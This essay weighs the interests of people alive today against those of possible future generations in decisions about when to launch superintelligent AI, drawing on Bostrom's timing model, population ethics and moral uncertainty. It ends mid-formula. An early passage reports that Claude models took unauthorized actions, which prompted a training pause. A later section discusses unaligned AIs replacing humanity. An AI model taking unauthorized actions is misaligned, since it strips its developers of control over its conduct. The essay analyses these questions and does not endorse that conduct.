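# How the value of the far future can outweigh people alive today in decisions about the pace of AI

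## The choice between faster AI and delay, and the moral views that disagree about it

Companies and governments have some control over how soon the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) arrives. Such systems may carry a risk of human extinction, which more time for safety research may lower. They may also speed up medicine enough to save people who would otherwise die of disease or old age, some of whom would die during a long delay. Whether a delay is justified depends on the size of the risk and on how fast safety research moves. It also depends on how much, if at all, people who do not exist yet and may never exist should count morally, which philosophers have disagreed about for decades.

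### The decision

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts these deaths as a harm of waiting to launch superintelligence, roughly AI far beyond human abilities. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of an illness. The patient can wait for a more skillful surgeon but may die first. Bostrom uses his model to look for the launch date that is best for people alive now, and he leaves the perspective that includes all possible future generations for later work.

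Some AI developers have already paused parts of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's own rules class as critical. Anthropic also paused some work after its Claude models took unauthorized actions, and it had resumed most of that work by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

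These pauses were short, and OpenAI justified its own by the need for security and control, not by the interests of future generations. At Bostrom's rate, about 2.4 million people die in two weeks. It is much harder to establish how many of those deaths would result from a pause, because a two-week break in one company's training may not delay medicine by two weeks. The link between delay and deaths is more plausible when the delay lasts several years.

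The ten-year example is a simplified case of the trade-off. Eight billion people are alive, and humanity can either launch an advanced AI system now, with a 5% risk of causing human extinction, or spend ten years on safety research and then launch with a 4% risk. A successful launch on either date brings medicine that greatly lengthens the lives of people still alive. Waiting therefore lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but those who die during the ten years miss the benefit. The percentages are illustrative, and the example leaves out complications such as other disasters that might strike during the wait and rival developers who might refuse to wait.

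### Who counts

Extinction is a catastrophe on almost any moral view because it would kill everyone alive. Moral views disagree about what else it would destroy.

On the total view, or totalism, an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, past, present and future. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord express a population's total as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being (an axiology is a ranking of outcomes as better or worse). Four people at a well-being of 50 make a total of 200, and sixteen people at 25 make 400, so the second population is better even though its members are on average half as well off. On this view, the loss from extinction includes the remaining years of the eight billion people alive today and all the good lives that would have come later.

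On the total view, a world of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a world of people who live superbly, however many billions the second world holds, as long as the first holds enough people. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone can accept the total view without accepting that everybody must always maximize the total, since the view ranks outcomes and leaves open what people owe each other. But on this view the size of the future still matters enormously.

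Person-affecting views start from a different intuition, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summarized in 1973 as "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley traces many of these views to two claims: that an outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If both are true, adding a happy person does not make the world better, because it is better for no one. Thornley argues against such views but grants their appeal. Part of that appeal is practical, since a duty to create new people seems perverse when people who already exist need help.

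The two simplest person-affecting views differ in whom they leave out:

- **Presentism**: only people who already exist when the choice is made count. (Greaves and Ord include past people too, but nothing anyone does now will change how well their lives went.) The value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of these people alone.
- **Necessitarianism**: only people who will exist whichever option the decision-maker picks count. The value of an outcome is the sum of their well-being.

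A child who will be born next year under every option counts under necessitarianism but not under presentism. This difference nearly disappears in the ten-year example. If an early launch ends in extinction, nobody is born afterward, so hardly anyone born after the early launch date is certain to exist under every option. Even if both launches succeed, having the new medicine ten years sooner would change which couples have children and when, so different children would be born. For decisions about the pace of AI, "the person-affecting view" can therefore mean the view that only people alive now count.

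Thornley imagines someone who makes people who will exist anyway slightly worse off in order to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. That version implies that this choice is wrong, because it does not count possible people at all, but almost nobody would think the choice is wrong. Many defenders of person-affecting views respond by counting the bad lives of possible people and ignoring the good ones, but they then have to defend this asymmetry.

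### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Greaves and Ord conclude that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain about these moral questions. Several impossibility theorems show that any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has some other implication that people find hard to believe. Yet people will make decisions about AI before philosophers settle these questions.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) examines how to act under moral uncertainty, meaning doubt that would remain even if a person knew all the relevant facts. In one example, members of a government considering a carbon tax know that it will make people alive now worse off and people in the future better off, but they don't know what to do because they don't know how to weigh one group against the other. A decision about delaying AI has the same structure, except that much about the facts is also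 uncertain.

Their default answer needs three terms. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, here the claim that a moral theory is true. The *choiceworthiness* of an option is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory. Its *expected choiceworthiness* is the sum, over all the theories a person takes seriously, of the credence in each theory times the choiceworthiness of the option on that theory:

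expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (choiceworthiness of A on theory *i*)

The rule is to choose the option with the highest sum. Greaves and Ord apply the same idea to the goodness of outcomes and call the result expected moral value. The table uses made-up scores to show how this works for someone who thinks the person-affecting view is nine times as likely to be true as the total view.

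| | Credence | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Total view | 10% | 0 | 200 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 9 | 20 |

Launching now scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and waiting scores 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the rule favors waiting, even though this person is 90% confident in a view on which launching is better. If the total view put only 50 points at stake, waiting would score 5 and lose. With two million points at stake, waiting would win even if the person gave the total view only a one in 100,000 chance of being right.

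This is *swamping*, in which one theory decides the combined verdict because its stakes are so large, even though credence in it is low. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering, and show that the total view tends to overpower its rivals as the number of possible future people grows. They compare the reasoning to the ordinary caution of locking a bicycle outside an office. The chance that someone will steal it on a given day if it is unlocked is probably below 5%, but the owner locks it anyway because losing it would be much worse than the trouble of turning a key.

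Swamping is sometimes hard to object to. Suppose someone has 99.9% credence in a theory on which every option is equally good. That theory adds the same amount to each option's score, so the remaining 0.1% settles the choice. Nothing is lost, since on the favored theory the choice makes no difference. Swamping is easier to object to in the ten-year example, because a great many lives are also at stake on the person-affecting view, and it can still lose to a view that the decision-maker thinks is probably false.

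The table also assumes that the 10 points on one theory and the 200 on the other are in the same unit. Neither theory includes a way to convert its points into the other's, and some philosophers deny that one exists. Multiplying the person-affecting view's scores by 100 would make the rule favor launching now.

### Two opposite complaints

Thornley gives an example in which possible future lives outweigh a life saved today. A donor can give $4,500 to a malaria charity, which would save a child who goes on to live 70 more good years, or to a charity that works to prevent nuclear war, which would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10^−16). If survival means 10^17 future lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives on average, or 700 years, so the total view counts it as ten times as good as the first.

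Suppose the donor is unsure about the total view, and a year of life for someone already alive is worth the same on both views. If the donor has a 10% credence in the total view, the two gifts are about equal. If the number of future lives rises from 10^17 to 10^23, the second gift matches the first at a credence of only about one in ten million. With numbers that large, even a donor who strongly doubts the total view would usually favor the second gift over helping the child.

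Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2026 forum reply about Bostrom's paper. Many people had told him that speeding up AI would be wrong even if the risk were low, because it might prevent so many future people from existing. He answered that, by this reasoning, more than 10^23 potential people would outweigh any competing consideration, making the billions now alive "a rounding error in the calculation." Barnett thinks the risk from AI is low, but he would reject a moral framework with this result even if he thought the risk were higher.

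His figure amounts to more than twelve trillion potential people for each person alive. The total view gives each living person the same weight as anyone else, as its defenders can point out, and the living are simply outnumbered. But this doesn't answer the complaint, which is about what happens to the living when someone acts on the sum. Moral uncertainty does little to soften the complaint either. Someone who shares Barnett's reaction and gives the total view a credence of just 1% still has to weigh the equivalent of 10^21 potential people against those alive today.

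In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that under some assumptions Bostrom's model recommends an immediate launch even at a 95% risk that everyone dies. He calls such advice reckless and writes that he cares about future generations, which the model leaves out. He would also want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a step. Häggström has also criticized a calculation that does count future people. Bostrom had estimated that cutting the risk to humanity's future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and in a 2016 book Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians using this as a guide to policy. *Full speed ahead!* raises the same objection to Bostrom's model more forcefully.

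A person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today, can still give some value to humanity's survival if satisfying people's wishes is good for them. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. Barnett doubts that they are strong enough to override people's interest in their own lives and their parents' lives, and he cites falling birth rates. Even if the wish for humanity to survive is strong, at most eight billion people hold it, and its weight does not grow with the number of descendants who might be born. Counting it would narrow the gap between this view and one that also counts possible future people, but most of the gap would remain.

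Bostrom wrote in the same discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", where delegates for different moral theories hold seats and bargain over what to do. Giving the total view a tenth of the seats might well lead to a different decision from giving it a tenth of the credence and adding up the value each theory assigns, weighted by credence. So when the total view settles the pace of AI for someone who thinks it is probably false, the reason may be how that person has chosen to combine the theories rather than how much the future matters.

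## What a delay costs the people alive today

Bostrom uses expected remaining years of life to measure what people alive today lose by waiting. This is the average number of years a person has left, given when the AI is launched and the risk that the launch kills everyone. Deaths from old age and deaths from a failed launch then count in the same unit.

### Launching now or never

In his simplest model the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine holds everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live around 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching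 raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life averages out to 42 years. The 97% figure is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and in the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom warned against reading it as an acceptable risk. He picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate how high that point can be.

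The threshold is so high because the model assumes that medicine stops aging. If AI added just 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one in three.

### Choosing a launch date

A launch can also come later, when it is safer. To find the best date, Bostrom gives everyone the same constant yearly risk of death before the launch, *m*0 = 1/40, and a much lower one after a successful launch, *m*1 = 1/1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*0 and shrinks by a fixed fraction *g* each year as safety research advances. After *t* years it is *p*0·e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The expected remaining life-years for a launch at time *t* are

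E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*0·*t*)) / *m*0 + e^(−*m*0·*t*) × (1 − *p*0·e^(−*rt*)) / *m*1

The first term is the time people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. The gain and the loss balance when the launch risk has fallen to (*m*0 − *m*1) / (*m*0 + *r*), so the best delay is

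*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*0(*m*0 + *r*) / (*m*0 − *m*1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The target risk depends on the death rate and the pace of safety research, but not on the starting risk. With no safety progress, *r* is zero and the target is 97%, as in the simpler model. Very fast progress makes the target low, but the risk falls to it quickly. The longest waits therefore tend to come from high starting risks and fairly slow progress.

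### The loss in the ten-year example

Launching now at a 5% risk gives 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 expected years per person. If the launch is ten years later at a 4% risk, 78% of today's people survive to see it. They can expect 0.96 × 1,400 = 1,344 years each, or about 1,047 years averaged over everyone alive now. Adding roughly nine years lived during the wait gives 1,056. Waiting therefore reduces life expectancy by about 274 years per person, or 2.2 × 10^12 life-years for eight billion people.

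Lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, but in the model nearly 1.8 billion people die during the ten-year wait. Even if research in that time removed the risk completely, people alive today could expect to live only about 1,099 more years, compared with 1,330 without the delay. If research instead cut the remaining risk by about 2.2% a year, the pace that gives the one-point reduction, the starting risk would have to exceed 51% before any delay raised their life expectancy.

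However, the model overstates the number of deaths. At the actual rate of 170,000 a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, roughly a third of the model's number. A constant yearly risk of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people alive today are far from old. With the actual death rate, the loss is closer to 80 years per person, or about 6.5 × 10^11 life-years in all, so the figure of 2.2 × 10^12 makes the case for speed look about three times as strong as it should. Waiting is still the worse choice, and would be narrowly worse even if it removed the whole risk.

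The assumed lifespan affects the loss much more. If AI gave people 60 remaining years instead of 1,400, they would lose an average of 3.3 years each from the ten-year wait, or 2.6 × 10^10 life-years in total, about 80 times less than in the 1,400-year case. If people could live for a million years, perhaps by copying their minds onto computers, the loss would be about 700 times greater than in the 1,400-year case. The best launch date hardly changes as lifespans grow beyond 1,400 years, but the life-years lost grow almost in proportion to lifespan. The assumed lifespan therefore matters when weighing the loss against the value of future generations.

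### When people alive today gain from waiting

The person-affecting view can also favor a long delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The target risk is then 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years to reach. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, because the added safety outweighs the deaths during the wait. Up to that point, delay benefits both people alive today and anyone who might be born later.

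The interests of people alive today and future generations start to conflict after 9.4 years. Launching after 20 years instead would lower the risk of extinction by another 12.5 percentage points, to about 6%. But people alive today would lose 96 expected years each, or 7.7 × 10^11 life-years in all. They would still have about 813 expected years each, which is more than if the launch were immediate. The lower risk could justify the longer wait only to someone who also counts future generations.

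Even at low risk, a short pause can be worth it if safety research moves quickly. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% justifies a wait of up to about five months in the model, or about a year and a half at the actual death rate. In the ten-year example, that one-point reduction takes ten years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before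 full deployment. If he is right about the pace of research, the person-affecting view supports a pause of months or a few years in many cases, and its disagreement with the total view is about longer pauses.

### How the value of a year changes the result

These calculations treat every year of life as equally valuable. Bostrom also considers cases where future years are discounted, where life is better after the launch, and where extra years matter less to someone who already has many. The table shows the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The last row applies his basic formula to a smaller medical benefit.

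| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, at 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, and life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, but extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years |
| AI adds 20 years instead of 1,360, with no discounting | 19.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries while leaving the danger of dying soon almost untouched. Writing ρ for the discount rate, the best delay becomes

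*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*0(*m*0 + ρ + *r*) / (*m*0 − *m*1)]

A 3% discount rate adds only about two years to the best delay, but it shrinks the loss in the ten-year example from 274 years per person to about five discounted years. Anyone who discounts later years for this reason also has to discount the lives of future generations, which are much further off.

If life after a successful launch is better than life today, people have more reason to hurry. This effect is limited because they also have more reason to take care not to lose that better life. With 3% discounting, even an unlimited improvement in the quality of life would not bring the best delay below about 3.6 years. Better lives can also make a higher discount rate shorten the best delay instead of lengthening it. When life after the launch is twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years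 to 5.7, since impatient people don't want to postpone the better life.

Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. To capture this, Bostrom gives *x* remaining years (discounted and adjusted for quality) a value of *x*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a lifespan then multiplies its value by about 1.67, too little to make the coin flip attractive. But he applies the formula to an average over people who survive the wait and people who die during it, so it captures people's aversion to a failed launch but not to dying of cancer two years before a successful one. Applying it to each person's own lifespan would probably shorten the recommended wait.

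None of these changes makes the wait worthwhile in the ten-year example, but a low enough death rate would. Waiting ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 4% would raise people's life expectancy if less than about 0.18% of them died each year during the wait, which is under a quarter of today's actual rate. Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-aging treatments developed without superintelligence could make the best launch date considerably later. He doubts they would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But he gives no probability that such treatments will arrive within a few decades, and they could change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

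### Young and old, rich and poor

Some people alive today already have a death rate that low. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of dying before the launch is about 0.07%, would gain around 14 expected years from the ten-year wait. The average loss of 274 years comes from people who are more likely to die before the launch.

The gap is wide at higher risks too. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. An estimate of what is best for "people alive today" therefore averages over people who would choose very different dates.

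Many moral views are prioritarian, meaning they give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this extra weight makes the best delay shorter, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. He thinks the argument for speed holds even though poor countries have younger populations, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

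The case against delay is weaker on what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. If so, a successful launch has much less benefit, and concern shifts toward the young, who could lose the rest of their 70 years in a failed launch. He accepts that the best delay would then be significantly longer.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view, suggesting that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older*, in which Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998) asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that life after 80 can matter a great deal to the person living it, even in poor health, but much weaker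 evidence that a person's ninth century would be worth as much as the first. Most of the 274-year loss consists of such distant years.

People also care about their families. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might want an earlier one for the sake of a parent, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. That is plausible for living relatives, but it leaves out people's concern for descendants who have not been born, since those descendants cannot yet want an earlier launch for the sake of their elders.

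### Häggström's criticism

This omission is one of Häggström's main complaints. More broadly, he objects that the calculation counts people's well-being and largely ignores their other preferences. He guesses, without survey data, that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, someone who launched an AI because of the calculation would be overruling the people the calculation was meant to benefit.

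His most alarming example, an immediate launch at a 95% risk of killing everyone, arises in the basic model when safety research makes no progress. Launching then gives 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 expected years, against 40 for never launching. With 3% discounting, never launching becomes the better choice at that risk, and it remains so when better lives and diminishing value are added. The example is a fair objection to maximizing raw life expectancy, but it doesn't apply to the fuller versions of the model.

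Häggström also accuses Bostrom of encouraging people to rush while remaining able to tell critics who find the conclusions reckless that they merely follow from one moral perspective. Bostrom does clearly state that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause or a badly run campaign for one could do harm. In a note introducing the online version, he adds that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors. Yet the abstract compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification and introduces the person-affecting stance only in the next sentence, so readers could easily remember the analogy but forget that it depends on that stance.

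A patient can refuse an operation, so the surgery comparison also raises the question of who decides. Häggström's demand for the consent of most of humanity applies here, but the paper does not discuss consent. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom argued that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks, and that the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it does not settle whether anyone could rightly act on the result without consent.

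Even a modest concern for future generations can delay the best launch date by years. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive now is about eight months away and gives them 1,120 expected years of life. Giving up a tenth of that leaves them 1,008 years and lets them wait 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction has fallen from about 19% to about 6%. The trade is much worse in the ten-year example, where people alive today give up a fifth of their life expectancy to lower the risk by one percentage point.

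## What a delay is worth if future lives count

On the total view, delay also prevents future lives, because a civilization that reaches the stars later has less time to populate them. Bostrom estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), more than twenty years before he built his model of launch dates. He considered human settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10^13 stars that includes our galaxy. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. Each century of delay would then prevent about that many lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

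Bostrom's estimate is much higher if the settlers are minds running on computers. He supposed that a star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17, so the supercluster could run 10^38 minds. Each second of delay would then prevent about 10^29 lives. Nobody knows whether either kind of settlement is possible, and Bostrom cared less about the exact numbers than about how huge they are.

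These numbers look like an overwhelming case for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a sliver of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last *T* years at a steady level, a delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by an amount Δ saves a fraction Δ. The two balance when

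*d* = Δ × *T*

If the future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years", and he concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

The argument works on any view that says good lives keep adding value however many there are and whenever they take place, so it doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom added that the loss from delay would still be enormous if later lives were discounted somewhat. But discounting greatly shortens the delay that a gain in safety can justify. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million.

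Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, but people now often use it for the value extinction would destroy. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests calling the latter "astronomical stakes".

Bostrom also considered what extinction would mean on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive in 2003 would live to see space settled, the six billion people of that year would lose about 40 years each. He thought this loss was in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not take priority over everything else. But he also thought it unwise to assume less than a 1% chance that some people then alive would benefit from space settlement. The benefit to them could be so large that even a 1% chance matters a great deal. To receive it, they would need speed as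 well as safety, and his 2026 model deals with the trade-off between the two.

### The gain in the ten-year example

In the ten-year example, waiting lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so on the total view the expected gain is 1% of the value that extinction would destroy. Two illustrative figures for that value cover a wide range.

The *small future* comes from Greaves and Ord. They suppose that humanity lasts another million years and that seven billion people are born each century and live for 100 years each, which makes 7 × 10^15 life-years. They consider a million years very conservative. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, a typical mammal species lasts one or two million, and the Sun will not dry out the Earth for over a billion. Even a small chance of surviving until then raises the expected length of humanity's future.

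The *large future* is 10^23 lives of 100 years each, or 10^25 life-years. Bostrom thought 10^23 people could live in the supercluster at one time. If that many lived there at any time for a billion years, the total would be ten million times higher, so the large future is far from an upper limit.

| | Small future | Large future |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years that extinction would destroy | 7 × 10^15 | 10^25 |
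| Gain from lowering the risk by one point | 7 × 10^13 | 10^23 |
| Loss to people alive today from waiting | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

The total view also counts people alive today, so their loss from a delay reduces the gain, but only by about 3% in the small future. Even 3% may be an overestimate, since new people might replace those who die. The ten years lost to the delay hardly matter in a future of a million years or more.

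These sums assume that nothing else threatens humanity during the wait, that a failed launch destroys everything of value, and that humanity is fairly safe after a successful one. Each assumption is open to doubt, and dropping one can make the total view favor speed.

### Other dangers during the wait

A safe superintelligence might protect humanity from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters. If so, every year without it is another year of exposure. Let *m* be the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, and suppose that a successful launch ends this risk. Humanity's chance of coming through is 95% if it launches now. If it waits ten years, the chance is

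e^(−10*m*) × 0.96

The danger of waiting equals the benefit of a safer launch when *m* is about 0.105% a year, or roughly 10% a century. Above that rate, the total view favors speed, and the case for speed gets stronger as the future gets larger.

The risk from natural disasters alone is far below this rate. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites Ord's estimate that the natural risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) is one in 10,000 over the next century. Ten years of that risk would cancel a thousandth of the gain from waiting. Ord puts the risk from climate change at one in 1,000, and ten years of that would cancel about a hundredth.

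Estimates that cover all causes are much higher. Ord gives one in six by 2100, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Both work out to roughly 0.2% a year. But they include the risk from AI, which is a reason to wait. Waiting would be the worse choice only if at least about half of the total came from other causes. Many people who give high estimates, including Ord, attribute a large share to misaligned AI and bioterrorism, and of these only bioterrorism counts against waiting.

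Some modelers may have used even higher rates. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a 2% discount rate, which one commenter interpreted as the yearly risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI and called "way too high". At that rate, humanity would have an 18% chance of destroying itself during the ten-year wait and would probably not survive the century.

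These figures are judgments about events that have never happened, and modestly adjusting them can change which option the total view favors in the ten-year example. The adjustment needed also depends on how much AI would reduce other risks. If a successful launch removed only half of those risks, they would have to be about twice as high to cancel the gain from delay.

### The best date for humanity's survival

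The same reasoning gives a best launch date for humanity as a whole. Suppose the only goal is to reach a safe future. The launch risk falls as in Bostrom's model, and the yearly background risk *m* lasts until a successful launch. The chance of reaching safety is

P(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*0·e^(−*rt*))

This chance is highest when the launch risk has dropped to *m* / (*m* + *r*), which takes

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*0(*m* + *r*) / *m*]

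This is nearly the formula for people alive today, with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of a person's yearly risk of death. A person's risk is much higher, which is the main reason the two views lead to different dates.

If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for people alive today is 9.4 years away. For humanity as a whole it depends on the background risk:

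| Background risk per year | Launch risk at the best date | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |
| 0.0001% (Ord's estimate for natural causes) | 0.0009% | 103 years |

At a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 38 years before launch raises humanity's chance of reaching safety from 50% to 95.4%. Waiting 9.4 years would raise it to 80.7%. Any launch between 30 and 50 years from now comes within about half a percentage point of the best result.

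Safety research may not keep up such a steady pace for decades. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, progress is fast at first but later slows to 2% a year. If the launch risk starts at 50% and the background risk is 0.1%, humanity's chances are best after a pause of about 78 years, compared with 1.3 years for people alive today. The slowdown makes the pause this long because even 2% progress a year is worth waiting for when the remaining launch risk is about 20% and the background risk is only 0.1%. If the launch risk starts at 5% instead, the best pause for humanity is a little over six years.

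In the ten-year example, where launch risk falls by about 2.2% a year, the best launch date depends heavily on the background risk. With a background risk of 0.01%, the best delay is 108 years. At 0.1%, it is about seven years, and waiting that long raises humanity's chances by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Above about 0.12%, no delay helps. Someone who fully accepts the total view could therefore support either an immediate launch or a century-long pause, depending on a background risk that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten.

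### If AI successors matter morally

Barnett (2024) argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that the usual case for delay is undermined because AIs that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilization of their own, whereas an asteroid strike might leave the universe empty. The total view counts well-being wherever it occurs, so if these AIs are conscious and their lives go well, their lives count as much as human lives would have.

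Barnett expects advanced AIs will probably be conscious, even if they are unaligned, meaning they do not share human preferences. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests to him that consciousness arises fairly easily in complex minds. The leading theories of consciousness also tend to explain it by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. Even an AI with a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might feel satisfaction at achieving it.

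Barnett also doubts that humans would use the universe as the total view recommends. Few people want to create as many happy beings as possible. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with computers running happy minds. He concludes that the value of delay on the total view is unclear and plausibly close to zero. He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people it kills, but that loss is already part of the calculation for people alive today.

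To put his argument into numbers, let *s* be the average value of a future under AI control, as a share of the value of one under human control, allowing for the chance that the AIs feel nothing. Lowering the risk by one point then gains only (1 − *s*) times as much as before. If *s* is one half, the gain in the ten-year example is halved but still far exceeds the loss to people alive today. In the small future, *s* has to reach about 97% before the gain falls below that loss. In the large future, the two values would have to be within about two parts in 100 billion of each other.

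Barnett's argument therefore matters mainly because it could reverse which choice the total view favors, and it seldom makes the stakes small. If AI successors would on average create even slightly more well-being than humans, the total view favors speed by an astronomical amount. It is approximately neutral, as Barnett suggests, only if the possibilities on each side balance almost perfectly, or if a person is so unsure of the balance that no estimate of *s* is worth acting on.

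*s* may be well below one. Barnett quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it is just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children. An "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space might pursue its version of profit without creating much that anyone would value. Training on human writing might give AIs human ideas about what is good, as Barnett expects, but AIs could know what people value without wanting it themselves.

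One commenter on Barnett's post objected that a small minority of people who deliberately try to create as much well-being as possible could produce far more of it than everyone else produces by accident. This minority might also get resources easily, because people who care mostly about status would compete for land on Earth and leave distant computing power to them. Barnett replied that AIs might be even more interested in creating well-being than humans are, since so few humans are interested in it now.

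The same commenter argued, more usefully, that humans who keep control can still create AI successors later. If it turned out that AIs could live better lives than people, humans could then hand over much of the universe to them. But if humans had died out, they could not take it back from AIs that felt nothing. On the total view, waiting to find out loses very little value as long as other risks are low. This reply depends on people acting on what they learn, which Barnett has given reasons to doubt.

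Barnett suspects that many supporters of a long delay care about the human species for its own sake. Such a person might delay a cure for aging by a century to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even if an equally happy AI civilization would replace humanity. Barnett rejects this attitude as a prejudice in favor of one species. Whether or not he is right, the attitude is a different moral view from the total view, so someone who holds it cannot use the total view's enormous numbers to support it.

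### If the danger never ends

A successful launch might be followed by other catastrophes. Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect a short future, and should therefore see less value in protecting it. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century, and each century it survives has the same value *v*. The expected value of the future is

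*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

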